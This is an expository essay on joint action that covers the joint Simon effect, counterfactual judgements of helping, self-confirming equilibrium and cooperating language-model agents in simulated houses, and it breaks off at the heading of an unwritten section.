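Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013), including Prinz, one of the original experimenters, raised the most serious objection to reading the joint Simon effect as task co-representation. They explain the effect by *referential coding*. When Ana is alone with one button, she has no reason to think of it as the left-hand one. When similar events happen next to her, she has to tell her own action apart from them, which is easiest to do by location, so she represents her press as "the one on the left". A finger pointing left then matches her response, and a finger pointing right conflicts with it. In this explanation, Ben matters because he makes noises and movements on the right, and Ana doesn't need to know what makes him press.

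If this is correct, something that moves and makes a noise should be able to replace Ben. Dolk and colleagues ran five experiments that varied how social the situation was, and one replacement was a Japanese waving cat. *A Meta-Analysis of the Joint Simon Effect* (Karlinsky, Lohse and Lam, 2017) reports that the cat produced the effect, but that objects stopped producing it when the experimenters changed their sounds and movements so that they were no longer event-like. *Metacontrol and joint action* (2020) cites further studies that found similar effects after replacing one of the two people with an object that produced events.

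A cat has no rule about coloured rings, so slower responses on incompatible trials don't by themselves show that someone has represented a partner's rule. People may still co-represent each other's tasks, since two different processes could slow responses in the same way. On an intermediate view, which Karlinsky and colleagues call *actor* co-representation, Ana represents Ben and the fact that they take turns, but not his specific task. The conflict is then over whose turn it is.

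Defenders of a social explanation point out that the effect depends on who the partner is. *To Merge or not* (2026) cites studies in which the effect was larger with close friends, members of one's own group, and partners people believed were acting intentionally. In *Group Membership Affects Spontaneous Mental Representation: Failure to Represent the Out-Group in a Joint Action Task* (2013), participants averaged 305.0 milliseconds on compatible trials and 307.4 on incompatible ones when they did the task alone, which was not a reliable difference.

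But referential coding also predicts larger effects with partners who resemble us. The more alike two people's actions seem, the more a person has to rely on location to tell them apart. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to findings that humanoid robots produce larger effects than mechanical-looking robots or wooden hand puppets. So larger effects with friends or humanoid robots are consistent with both explanations.

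The findings on friendship also conflict. Ford and Aberdein (2015), in *Exploring social influences on the joint Simon task*, tested 44 people beside either a friend or a stranger and found no difference in the joint Simon effect. The effect also remained when participants repeated the task with nobody next to them. They had all done the joint version first, so they may still have been thinking of their button as the one on the left, or of the absent partner's task.

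A better test would keep the partner in the chair, pressing equally often, and change only his rule. The 2003 experiment did roughly this, so its comparison of partners' rules is more informative than the basic effect. Its results would be hard to explain if people noticed only that something was happening beside them. But a person who heard a press from the right whenever the finger pointed right could learn to expect it without being told the rule.

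### How large is the effect?

Karlinsky and colleagues combined results from 39 papers with more than 2,000 participants. They expressed the effect as Cohen's *d*, which here is

d = (M_incompatible − M_compatible) / SD,

where the two M terms are average response times and SD measures how much response times vary between people. If SD is 40 milliseconds, a *d* of 0.25 is a delay of 10 milliseconds. The estimates were:

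| Data | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone with one button | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| Joint task, all samples | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Joint task, samples of more than 24 people | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that journals were less likely to publish small studies that found nothing. Karlinsky and colleagues therefore think the true effect is probably closer to 0.17. None of the papers reported working out in advance how many participants the study needed. Only 13 of the 39 included people doing the task alone, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of an effect is due to the partner.

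A newer preprint, *A four-level meta-analysis and review of the joint Simon effect*, covers 80 studies and 7,042 participants and gives a much larger figure, 0.60, or 0.72 for experiments that closely follow the original. The two analyses may not use the same scale, and the same delay in milliseconds can look small or fairly large depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. Each person in these experiments has two average response times, one for compatible and one for incompatible trials. If r is the correlation between them across people and both have standard deviation SD, the difference between them has a standard deviation of SD × √(2(1 − r)). With a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.45 × SD, and dividing by it instead of SD would turn Karlinsky and colleagues' 0.26 into 0.58.

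The effect seems to be real on either estimate, but its size doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because they all predict slower responses beside another person. The preprint also compared studies with different characteristics and concluded that the effect reflects social representations of the partner "at least partly", so referential coding could explain the rest. *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect* (2025) still describes the mechanisms as unclear after two decades of research.

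### What does a person know when she knows the rule?

Even if the original interpretation is correct and Ana does represent Ben's rule, she still knows very little about what he would do in other situations. The experimenter has told them both what to do, and in 400 trials with him she sees a green ring about 200 times. On a red trial, green is another situation, but she only has to wait a few seconds to see how he responds to it. The task doesn't test whether she could work out what he would do if a blue ring appeared or his button jammed.

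The representation might also be fairly basic. The lecture notes *Task Co-Representation* define a task representation as a link between an event, such as a timer ringing, and a motor representation of an action, such as taking the stew out of the oven. When the event occurs, someone with this link becomes disposed to prepare the action *herself*. The notes suggest that these links may be the same ones that underlie habits. They also distinguish co-representing something from representing another person's representation of it. Ana could have a link from "green" to "press" without thinking "if the ring were green, Ben would press". The link would be enough to explain why she has to hold back, but she couldn't use it to predict how Ben differs from anyone else in his place.

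People sometimes use what they know about a partner's task to predict what that particular partner will do. In the 2017 review *Joint Action*, Vesper and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs had to jump forward and land at the same time. The partners jumped different distances and could not see or hear each other. Knowing how far the other person had to jump was enough for them to predict when he would land and adjust their own jumps. Unlike in the joint Simon task, knowing the partner's task was useful, and people had to work out the landing time from the distance themselves. But they could do this by imagining how long the jump would take *them*, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people predict partners who would act differently.

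### Judging whether someone helped

People can reason about situations that didn't happen when they judge what others have done. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, studied how observers decide whether one agent has helped another. Participants watched step-by-step animations in which a red agent tried to reach a star before time ran out. A blue agent could move one box to clear or block red's path.

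Wu and colleagues modelled these judgements in two parts. One part infers from blue's moves whether it intends to help or hinder. The other removes blue from the scene, runs red's policy many times with some randomness, and calculates how likely the outcome would have been to change:

Counterfactual = p(o′ ≠ o),

where o is what happened and o′ is what would have happened without blue. The model predicts how responsible people hold blue by adding the two parts together, with a weight for each.

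In the first experiment, 200 people each watched 30 scenarios. One quarter judged blue's intention, another its effort, another its responsibility for the outcome, and the last whether red would have succeeded without blue. Judgements about red's success without blue matched the simulations closely (r = 0.97). In two scenarios where red reached the star, people thought blue had tried equally hard to help, but held it more responsible in the one where red couldn't have succeeded alone.

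A second experiment, with 150 people, used agents that reasoned about each other. Blue might pick up a box as if to clear the way and then leave it where it was. Wu and colleagues used the average judgements of intention and of what would have happened to predict the separate group's judgements of responsibility. For comparison, they also tried a few visible features, such as the number of steps each agent took. The correlations were:

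| Used to predict responsibility | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The counterfactual added only a little to intention in the simpler scenarios, but considerably more when blue could mislead red. Even in the second experiment, the combined model was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility. A model with only intention or only the counterfactual was a better fit for the other 36, so people may differ in what they pay attention to.

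Judging what difference an act made is different from judging what the person would have done in another situation. Suppose that oil catches fire, Ben covers the pan, and Ana wonders whether he saved the kitchen. She has to imagine the same fire without Ben's action and work out what would have happened next. If a colleague standing nearby would have covered the pan anyway, Ben made little difference. To know Ben's disposition, she has to imagine a different situation and work out what he would do, such as whether he would look for a fire blanket or run if the lid were out of reach. She could be certain that he saved the kitchen and still have no idea what he would do without the lid.

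The two judgements are connected, because judging the difference one agent made often requires knowing another agent's dispositions. To decide whether blue helped, participants had to work out what red would have done without it. They never saw red alone in the same room, so they had to infer its path from its goal and the position of the boxes. The joint Simon task doesn't test this kind of inference. But red was easy to predict because it always wanted the star and planned efficiently to get there, so participants didn't need to know how one red agent might differ from another. They were also spectators with time to think, so we can't assume that people make such inferences while acting with someone.

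In a third experiment, Wu and colleagues tested what people expect an agent to learn about its partner. Red and blue met twice in the same room, and red always failed the second time. Some participants saw both rounds and others saw only the second. Those who saw both held red more responsible for its failure (72.7 versus 44.0 on a scale of 0 to 100), apparently because they thought it should have known by then whether to count on blue or avoid it. But blue took the same actions in both rounds, so red could have known what to expect just by remembering the first. Participants were not asked to judge whether red should have foreseen what blue would do in a room where they had never met.

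## When does cooperation depend on knowing a partner's dispositions?

If an agent can bring about a new situation, it has a practical reason to work out what its partner would do in it. Suppose that Ana and her partner make soup. She usually chops while he cooks, and they finish 6 soups a shift. Ana suspects they should swap, because she is the better cook and he is faster with a knife. If she goes to the stove and he moves to the chopping board, they will make 10 soups. If he stays at the stove, nobody chops and they make none. Assume for now that they can't discuss it, and that they can't change places during a shift.

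Her partner may be Ben, who would move to the board, or Carl, who would not:

| What Ana does | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Chops as usual | cooks (6 soups) | cooks (6 soups) |
| Goes to the stove | moves to the board (10 soups) | stays at the stove (0 soups) |

Ben and Carl are *matched partners*, meaning they behave alike in the situations that usually arise and differently in others. After a month of the usual division, Ana may be able to predict her partner's next action every time. She still can't tell which division is better, because that depends on what he would do if she left the board.

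Watching him for another month wouldn't help. If *h* is everything she has seen so far, Bayes' rule gives the odds that her partner is a Ben and not a Carl:

P(Ben | h) / P(Carl | h) = [P(h | Ben) / P(h | Carl)] × [P(Ben) / P(Carl)].

Both men would have produced *h* with the same probability, so the term in the first brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Real partners are rarely so alike, so a man who glances at the board whenever Ana steps away from it may be giving her a clue about his disposition.

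Let *p* be the probability, in Ana's opinion, that her partner would move. Changing for a single shift yields 10*p* soups on average, which beats 6 only if *p* is above 0.6. If they have more shifts ahead of them, she can also try the change once and then keep whichever division turned out better. At *p* = 0.5, the trial shift yields 5 soups on average. Each later shift yields 10 or 6 with equal probability, or 8 on average. Over N shifts the total is

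5 + 8(N − 1) = 8N − 3,

compared with 6N for never trying. The trial therefore pays from two shifts on (13 soups against 12). For other values of *p*, it pays when N is greater than 3(1 − *p*)/(2*p*), so Ana needs at least 14 shifts if *p* is 0.1 and 149 if it is 0.01.

If someone told Ana in advance which kind of partner she had, she could expect 8N soups. For two or more shifts at *p* = 0.5, that is only 3 soups more than she could expect if she found out by trial, however long they work together. But this assumes that one trial settles the question and that a failed trial loses only a shift's soup. If failure also spoiled the ingredients for 100 soups, Ana would need at least 27 shifts to justify the risk. Some dispositions are too dangerous to test at all, such as whether Carl would reach for water if the oil caught fire. Knowing a partner's dispositions in advance is most valuable when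 the partners have little time together or when the wrong response would do a lot of damage.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Ana may never try the change because she is sure her partner would stay at the stove. If her partner is Ben, she is wrong, but nothing that happens in the kitchen will show her this.

*Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a pattern of play in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all follow their strategies. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that don't arise. In a *Nash equilibrium*, players must be right about those too. Ana and Ben are in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Ana chops because she wrongly thinks they would otherwise make no soup, Ben cooks because she is chopping, and they make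 4 fewer soups a shift than they could.

With Carl, Ana's belief would be true, and the pair would be in a Nash equilibrium. Carl would be responding poorly if he stayed at the stove after Ana left the board, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require sensible responses in situations that never arise. Both pairs are therefore stuck at 6 soups a shift, even though Ana is wrong about her flexible partner and right about Carl, who is stubborn. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that this is a general problem. With two players, one individual in each role and known probabilities for any chance events, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same observable outcome as some Nash equilibrium.

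The outcomes can differ when many individuals fill each role. In a large restaurant chain, some cooks in Ana's position might try the new division and keep it, while others never try it, even though all their partners would respond the same way. Fudenberg and Levine also claimed in 1993 that a condition they called consistency, together with some others, would guarantee a Nash outcome, but Kamada (2010) disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

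Pessimistic mistakes last longer than optimistic ones. If Ana wrongly expects Carl to move, she changes places, makes no soup and knows by the next day that she was wrong. The 2009 article illustrates an optimistic mistake with a dictator who taxes a peasant's corn. The peasant can eat his seed, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. The dictator takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant plants because he can expect to keep 1.5 on average. An econometrician then sees that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes only 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. When the dictator follows this advice, the peasant eats his seed and the dictator gets nothing.

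The econometrician's figures were accurate, but they all came from years when the peasant had some hope of a low tax. The dictator will at least discover the mistake when revenue disappears. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a government gets no such evidence when it rejects a good policy because it is wrong about how people would respond.

A small experiment can also mislead. In another of their examples, two countries attract a foreign investor by granting it monopolies. If one country stops, the investor moves all its money to the other, which suggests that monopolies are necessary. But if both stopped, the investor would stay in both, and total welfare per country would be 4 instead of about 3.3. Similarly, if Ana leaves the board for a minute, Ben may assume she has gone to fetch more carrots, but he might still move if she picked up his ladle.

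Laboratory games give some idea of how much money players lose through such ignorance. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing doubles the total amount at stake, but a player who continues earns less than by stopping if the other player stops at the next turn. Fudenberg and Levine compared what players earned with the most they could have earned, given how others actually played. Players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as generous players gave away at the end, and they could have discovered their loss only by continuing. These results don't show that the players' beliefs had settled into an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine note that people usually play only about ten rounds of a related bargaining game, too few to learn how often others would refuse a particular offer.

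People who expect to play for longer have more reason to experiment, but according to the 2009 article, even very patient players may learn only what happens one step away from their usual pattern. Experiments are worth less in situations further from the pattern because those situations come up so rarely. Ana might learn that Ben moves to the board when she takes the stove, but not what he would do if the stove then broke.

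### Working it out from what the partner wants

Ana might be able to predict Ben's response without testing it. Self-confirming equilibrium is meant for players who know nothing in advance about each other's behaviour or payoffs, as Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine explain in *Payoff information and self-confirming equilibrium*. But Ana may know that Ben wants to make as much soup as possible. If she also knows that he can see the empty board and understands what will happen if he ignores it, she can conclude that he will move. Fudenberg and Levine show that this kind of reasoning rules out the worse pattern in two-stage games, where one player acts and the other sees the action and responds.

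This seems promising for artificial agents that receive a common reward, since they already have the same goal. But Carl may share Ana's goal and still do the wrong thing, as with the burning oil. He may not realise that he is faster with a knife, or someone may once have told him never to leave a hot stove.

The reasoning is also less reliable over longer sequences. When a partner does something unexpected, an agent may conclude that it was wrong about the partner's goals. If Ana walks to the stove without explanation, Ben may think she is unhappy with his cooking, and what he does next will depend on how he interprets her move.

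### Learning to predict what actually happens

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) models players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the strategy that seems best. The paper proves that if the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs are compatible if, for example, they give the true strategies some positive probability, however small.

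The theorem is about the play that actually occurs. Suppose that Ana gives Ben's strategy a probability of 0.1 and Carl's 0.9, and that her partner is Ben. Her beliefs meet the theorem's condition, and she predicts every action correctly from the first shift. If each shift matters to her 90% as much as the one before, trying the change is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 0.13. So although she is rational and her predictions are correct, she never tries the change and keeps making 6 soups a shift.

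It isn't clear how often players can even predict each other accurately. Nachbar (1996) identified a potential conflict between predicting well and choosing well. A player who is learning about the other adjusts to what she learns, and may arrive at a strategy that the other's beliefs ruled out. Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* describes very simple games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs and almost never learn to predict each other even approximately. These results limit what players can learn about each other's actual behaviour, and they don't show how Ana could learn about behaviour she never sees.

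### Cooperators who look alike

Partners with different dispositions can also act identically when interests conflict. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. When the game is repeated, one strategy is to cooperate unconditionally. Another, *tit-for-tat*, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. As long as an agent cooperates, a partner using either strategy will cooperate in every round, so an agent that always predicts "cooperate" is always right.

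The difference appears if the agent defects once and then goes back to cooperating. Against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps the extra 2 points. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next, 1 point less than if it had cooperated in both. A selfish agent that knew its partner was an unconditional cooperator would always defect, so knowing a partner's dispositions can also make exploitation easier.

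Knowing a partner's strategy also helps an agent that intends to cooperate when something goes wrong. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. An agent that recognises its partner is playing tit-for-tat can end this by accepting one punishment and cooperating anyway. That won't work with a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, but this partner looks just like a tit-for-tat player until then. Defecting once to tell them apart would permanently end cooperation with such a partner, whereas a failed experiment in the kitchen wastes only one shift.

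### Helping a partner who falters

The philosopher Michael Bratman defines cooperation partly by how partners respond to each other's mistakes. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity: partners respond to each other as they act, are committed to the activity, and are committed to supporting each other. Bratman describes two people who adjust to each other as they sing a duet, although neither would help if the other faltered. In his view, they sing together intentionally, but their duet is not a shared cooperative activity.

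Two singers who would not help each other if one faltered may, if neither does, sound exactly like two singers who would. On Bratman's account, only the second pair is cooperating in the full sense. Whether people are cooperating can therefore depend on what they would do in a situation that never arises.

A singer could be committed to helping her partner without the partner knowing it, so this commitment alone doesn't settle what partners need to know. But Bratman's related account of shared intention includes a condition about knowledge. According to *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, a lecture by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, the account requires each person to intend that they do something together, and to intend that this come about because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. These intentions must also be common knowledge between them.

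To show what goes wrong without such conditions, Bratman describes a man who intends that he and another person go to New York together, and plans to get her there in the boot of his car. Someone who relies on a partner's own intention needs some idea of how the partner would respond if plans changed, but this man doesn't, because he has left her no choice.

Other philosophers think Bratman requires too much. Ludwig (2020), in a chapter of *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, treats readiness to help as a condition of *full* cooperation, along with a shared intention, full effort and the absence of conflicting aims. He holds that only the shared intention is necessary for cooperation of any kind. Chess players cooperate in playing a game while each tries to beat the other, and workers who stage a slowdown still cooperate with management to some extent. On this view the unhelpful singers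 are also cooperating, though not fully. Ritchie, in the same book, drops the requirement of a shared intention for large organisations. In her example, members of a spy network may cooperate by playing their roles even if they don't know the network's aim. Butterfill's lecture describes a still more minimal case, a swarm of bees whose actions are collectively directed at finding a nest without any need for intentions or commitments.

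The minimalists are right that people can do a great deal together without being ready to help each other, and the bees manage with much less. Part of the disagreement is about which activities count as "cooperation", which an engineer doesn't need to settle. It matters more to the engineer that a partner's readiness to help can affect what an agent should do before anything goes wrong. A singer can attempt a harder duet if she knows that her partner would cover for a missed entry, but she should choose an easier one if she thinks he would not. His disposition therefore affects the concert even if she never misses an entry, though it matters very little if they only ever sing a piece she finds very easy.

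### When can an agent do without this knowledge?

Ana can ignore her partner's dispositions if knowing them wouldn't change what she does. For example, if the new division made 7 soups even when her partner stayed at the stove, she should change places whether her partner is Ben or Carl.

A cook can also ignore her partner's dispositions when roles are fixed. If the restaurant doesn't allow cooks to swap stations, she doesn't need to know how her partner would respond to a swap. Ritchie's spies need to know what their own roles require and perhaps what to expect from the people they deal with, but not how those people would behave in a different organisation. Knowing this is no longer enough when someone is ill or a role goes unfilled.

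When the same situations recur, a record of what the partner did last time may be all an agent needs. If Ana and her partner swap places every Friday, she has already seen how he responds. A partner who must choose before seeing her choice is also easier to learn about, because he can't respond to it. Fudenberg and Kamada note that if a game has one round of simultaneous moves and players see the outcome each time, we can expect any stable pattern to be a Nash equilibrium. They contrast this with games with several steps, where players may never see what others would do at points the game hasn't reached.

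A shared convention can replace knowledge of the individual partner. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road need only know which side people drive on, and players of the card game Hanabi can agree in advance on what a hint means. People can sometimes coordinate without an agreement. In the *hi-lo game*, two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. Each gets a large prize if both choose "high", a small one if both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Guala, also in *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency*, argues that people solve such problems by asking which solution is best for both, and don't need to reason about each other's beliefs.

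The soup example would have the same structure if both cooks had to choose at the same time whether to change stations, with 10 soups if both change, 6 if neither does and none if only one does. Two cooks who both look for the best joint solution will change, and neither needs to study the other first. But this works only if the partner reasons the same way. If Ana changes stations and Carl stays at the stove out of habit, they will make no soup.

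Finally, an agent needs to know less about its partner's dispositions if it can watch the partner and respond in time. Suppose that Ana no longer has to stay where she started, and can see after a twentieth of the shift that her partner hasn't moved. She can then go back to the board, and they still make 5.7 soups. Trying the change is now worthwhile even for a single shift if *p* is above about 0.07. Similarly, the directors who could see their builders' Lego blocks could correct a misplaced block without having predicted the mistake. Watching doesn't help if the partner's response causes harm before the agent can react. If Ana finds out that Carl throws water on burning oil only when she sees him do it, she is too late to stop him.

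## Do AI agents cooperate better when they share perception and predict each other?

An agent might not need to know much about its partner if it can watch the partner and change course in time. Szlatincsán and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents do chores in simulated houses. They varied whether each agent could see what its partner was doing, whether the two shared what they knew about objects, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action. Seeing the partner and sharing knowledge mostly helped, but having to predict the partner's next action nearly always made the pair less successful.

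### Two agents in a house

The tasks come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), which has 100,000 tasks for a robot and a simulated human sharing a house. Each is an instruction in ordinary English, such as to move all the dirty plates to the sink. Some set an order, such as clearing the candles off a table before bringing the plates. Others include jobs the robot can't do, such as washing dishes, so the human has to do them. A program checks each task's requirements, about five on average, and counts the task as a success only if the pair meets all of them.

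Chang and colleagues found that two agents could be slower than one. When each agent had its own language model, tasks took an average of 3,295 simulator steps (small units of time in the simulated house), compared with 2,519 for a single agent. When one model chose both agents' actions, the pair took 2,298. The success rate was 73% or 74% in all three cases.

Chang and colleagues conclude that knowing or inferring a partner's intentions can save time. But the model that controlled both agents didn't have to infer anything, because it had full information about both and decided what each would do. So we can't tell from the comparison how much time it saved by sharing perception, by knowing the partner's next action, or by choosing the two actions together.

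Szlatincsán and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these influences. They used 1,000 of the tasks and gave each agent its own model and no way to send messages. The model picks an action, such as exploring the bedroom or putting a cup on a table, and the software carries it out while the partner does something else. Both agents know the layout of the house but have to find the objects. In the basic version, each agent learns about objects only by seeing them itself.

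The researchers then switched three additions on or off. *Seeing the partner* gives an agent a short description of what its partner is visibly doing, such as "Walking in hallway_1" or "Picking apple_0", whenever the two are in the same room. It also adds the objects the partner currently perceives to the agent's own record. *Exchanging knowledge* updates both agents' records when they meet in a room, adding everything either has found out about objects since the task began. *Prediction* requires the model to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

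These three additions give eight combinations. Szlatincsán and colleagues tested each one with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents in a pair always ran the same model.

### What the agents gained by sharing

The table gives results without prediction. The percentages are wasted effort, the ratio of unnecessary object rearrangements to all actions. The numbers in brackets are average simulator steps.

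| Information shared | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% (4,214) | 39.4% (3,056) | 44.3% (4,118) | 38.2% (3,857) |
| Exchanging knowledge | 69.6% (4,914) | 43.0% (3,041) | 38.2% (3,081) | 34.8% (2,951) |
| Seeing the partner | 58.5% (4,022) | 36.5% (3,425) | 33.0% (3,193) | 28.1% (3,112) |
| Both | 58.5% (3,781) | 36.5% (3,095) | 33.3% (2,911) | 27.5% (2,794) |

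Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model and shortened Gemini's tasks by 22%. Exchanging knowledge shortened tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, and reduced wasted effort for both. The two effects overlap more than Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that seeing the partner improves the quality of the work and exchanging knowledge improves its efficiency.

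Neither kind of information clearly helped the agents complete more tasks. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 82.3% to 83.6% when its agents could see each other, and Gemini's rose from 80.4% to 81.2%. With 1,000 tasks, each rate has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The Lego pairs were likewise faster but not more accurate when the director could see the builder's work.

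The agents also didn't divide the work differently. In every run, the robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks. It usually finished before the human, probably because only the human could clean, fill or switch on objects, and somebody often had to carry them to the right place first. Sharing information mainly shortened the time the human spent working alone at the end.

To test whether agents waste effort only because they don't know where things are, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models complete, current knowledge of every object in the house. The 70B pairs then needed 43% fewer steps, but their wasted effort fell only from 39.4% to 35.6%. Much of the waste therefore came from poor coordination, such as both agents going after the same object.

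When these pairs could also see each other, wasted effort fell again, to 31.5%, but their success rate stayed at 76.9%. These agents already knew about all the objects, so the fall in wasted effort is better evidence for the value of seeing a partner's actions than the main experiment provides. There, an agent that saw its partner also learned about the objects its partner perceived, so either kind of information might have helped.

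### Shared perception without joint attention

When agents using the small Llama model exchanged knowledge but couldn't see each other, their success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, and they wasted more effort than in any other condition. When they could also see each other, their success rate rose to 62.3%.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the small model failed to track which agent was doing what, because the exchange updates an agent's record without showing where the new information came from. Suppose an entry for a clean pot on the counter appears in Ana's list of what is in the kitchen. If she doesn't know that Ben has just put it there for his sauce, she may use it for her soup. The researchers have proposed testing this explanation by labelling each new entry with the agent that supplied it, but they have not yet done so.

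The exchange is therefore shared perception, not joint attention. Labels alone wouldn't change that, because Ana would learn that Ben had seen the pot but not that he knew she had seen it too. In this experiment, the instructions never tell an agent that its partner can see it or has received its knowledge, so it has no reason to hold up a cup to ask where the cup should go, as the Lego builders did with their blocks.

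An earlier experiment came closer to testing joint attention. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simple grid world, where each agent had to get an apple by using the correct one of two objects. After the agent made eye contact with a scripted peer, the peer named the colour of the correct object. Agents succeeded 95.9% of the time.

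In a harder version, the peer also named a colour before eye contact, choosing at random between the two objects. The agent should have ignored this, because the peer wasn't yet talking to it. Kovač and colleagues trained eight agents, which failed to learn to distinguish cues given before eye contact from those given after it.

Kovač and colleagues think the random colour was hard to ignore because it was right half the time. A simple calculation supports this. An agent that goes to whichever colour it has heard, and guesses if it has heard both, is always right when the two cues agree and right half the time when they differ. It therefore succeeds in ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75% of attempts while ignoring eye contact, so training rewards it only modestly more for learning a better strategy.

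The failure may therefore be better evidence about how these agents learn than about joint attention. Success wouldn't have been conclusive either, because an agent could solve the task with the rule "ignore colours until after eye contact" without representing what the peer was aware of.

Agents did better when they only had to work out what a peer could see. In another of Kovač and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a reward for eating an apple only if the peer wasn't looking. Agents that could see the peer still made mistakes, but they did better than agents from which the researchers had hidden it. More recent work with language models has also focused on this one-way knowledge. For example, Szlatincsán and colleagues cite *PerspAct* (2025) as work where agents reason from a partner's visual perspective.

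### Telling agents to predict

Once Szlatincsán and colleagues told the agents to predict each other, the pairs completed fewer tasks. This table gives their success rates in per cent, first without prediction and then with it:

| Information shared | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Exchanging knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
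| Seeing the partner | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Success fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as 7.1 points. Across all 16, it fell by an average of 3.9 points. The exception was the small Llama model in the condition where exchanging knowledge had already hurt its performance, and its gain of 1.9 points was within the margin of error. Success also fell in all four comparisons where the Llama agents had complete knowledge of the objects.

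The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be noise. If prediction made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the probability of at least 15 out of 16 going the same way would be

2 × (16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0005.

But the comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same tasks and only four models. If we count each model once, success fell on average for all four, which would happen by chance one time in eight. However, DeepSeek's largest fall is nearly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Prediction under these instructions seems to have lowered success for at least some of the models. We can't tell whether it would do the same for others, because only four were tested and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

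The agents thought about each other more when instructed to predict each other. DeepSeek's robot mentioned its partner in 39% of its reasoning steps without the instruction and in nearly all of them with it. Researchers who judged cooperation by how often an agent's reasoning mentions its partner would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Naming the next action

The accuracy of the predictions depends on what counts as correct. The two agents rarely choose actions at the same moment, so when one makes a prediction, the other is usually in the middle of an action. For example, if the human is walking to a table and will then put a cup on it, the robot is right under *lenient* scoring if it predicts either "navigate to the table" or "place the cup". Under *strict* scoring, only "place the cup" counts.

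Across all models and conditions, agents named the right type of action about 43% of the time on average under lenient scoring and 27% under strict scoring, an average relative loss that Szlatincsán and colleagues put at 36.5%. The best strict score was 35.4% when agents had to find the objects and 45.9% when they had complete knowledge of them.

Getting the details right was harder still. The probability that a prediction is entirely correct is

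P(type and details correct) = P(type correct) × P(details correct | type correct).

With both kinds of shared information, the robot in the larger Llama pair correctly predicted both the human's next action and the objects involved only 23.2% of the time under strict scoring (0.354 × 0.655 = 0.232).

Seeing the partner also helps less under strict scoring. When the larger Llama robot had complete knowledge of the objects, seeing the human raised its lenient accuracy from 57.0% to 65.6%, but its strict accuracy went from 43.8% to 43.5%. Seeing the human helped the robot recognise what the human was doing, but not predict what the human would do next. When the agents had to find the objects, about half of the improvement from seeing the partner remained under strict scoring, perhaps because seeing the partner also gave them information about the objects.

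Some of the robot's mistakes had little to do with anticipating its partner's choices. When DeepSeek's agents shared no information, 39% of the robot's predictions came after its partner had finished, when the only correct answer was "done". A robot that always answered "done" would have been right at least 39% of the time, about twice the 18.7% that DeepSeek's robot scored under strict scoring. Even when the agents shared both kinds of information, the robot scored 31.5%, only one percentage point more than the 30.5% it could have scored by always answering "done". It would be worth making sure that such agents can tell when a partner has stopped working before asking whether they can anticipate its decisions.

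### Why might prediction do harm?

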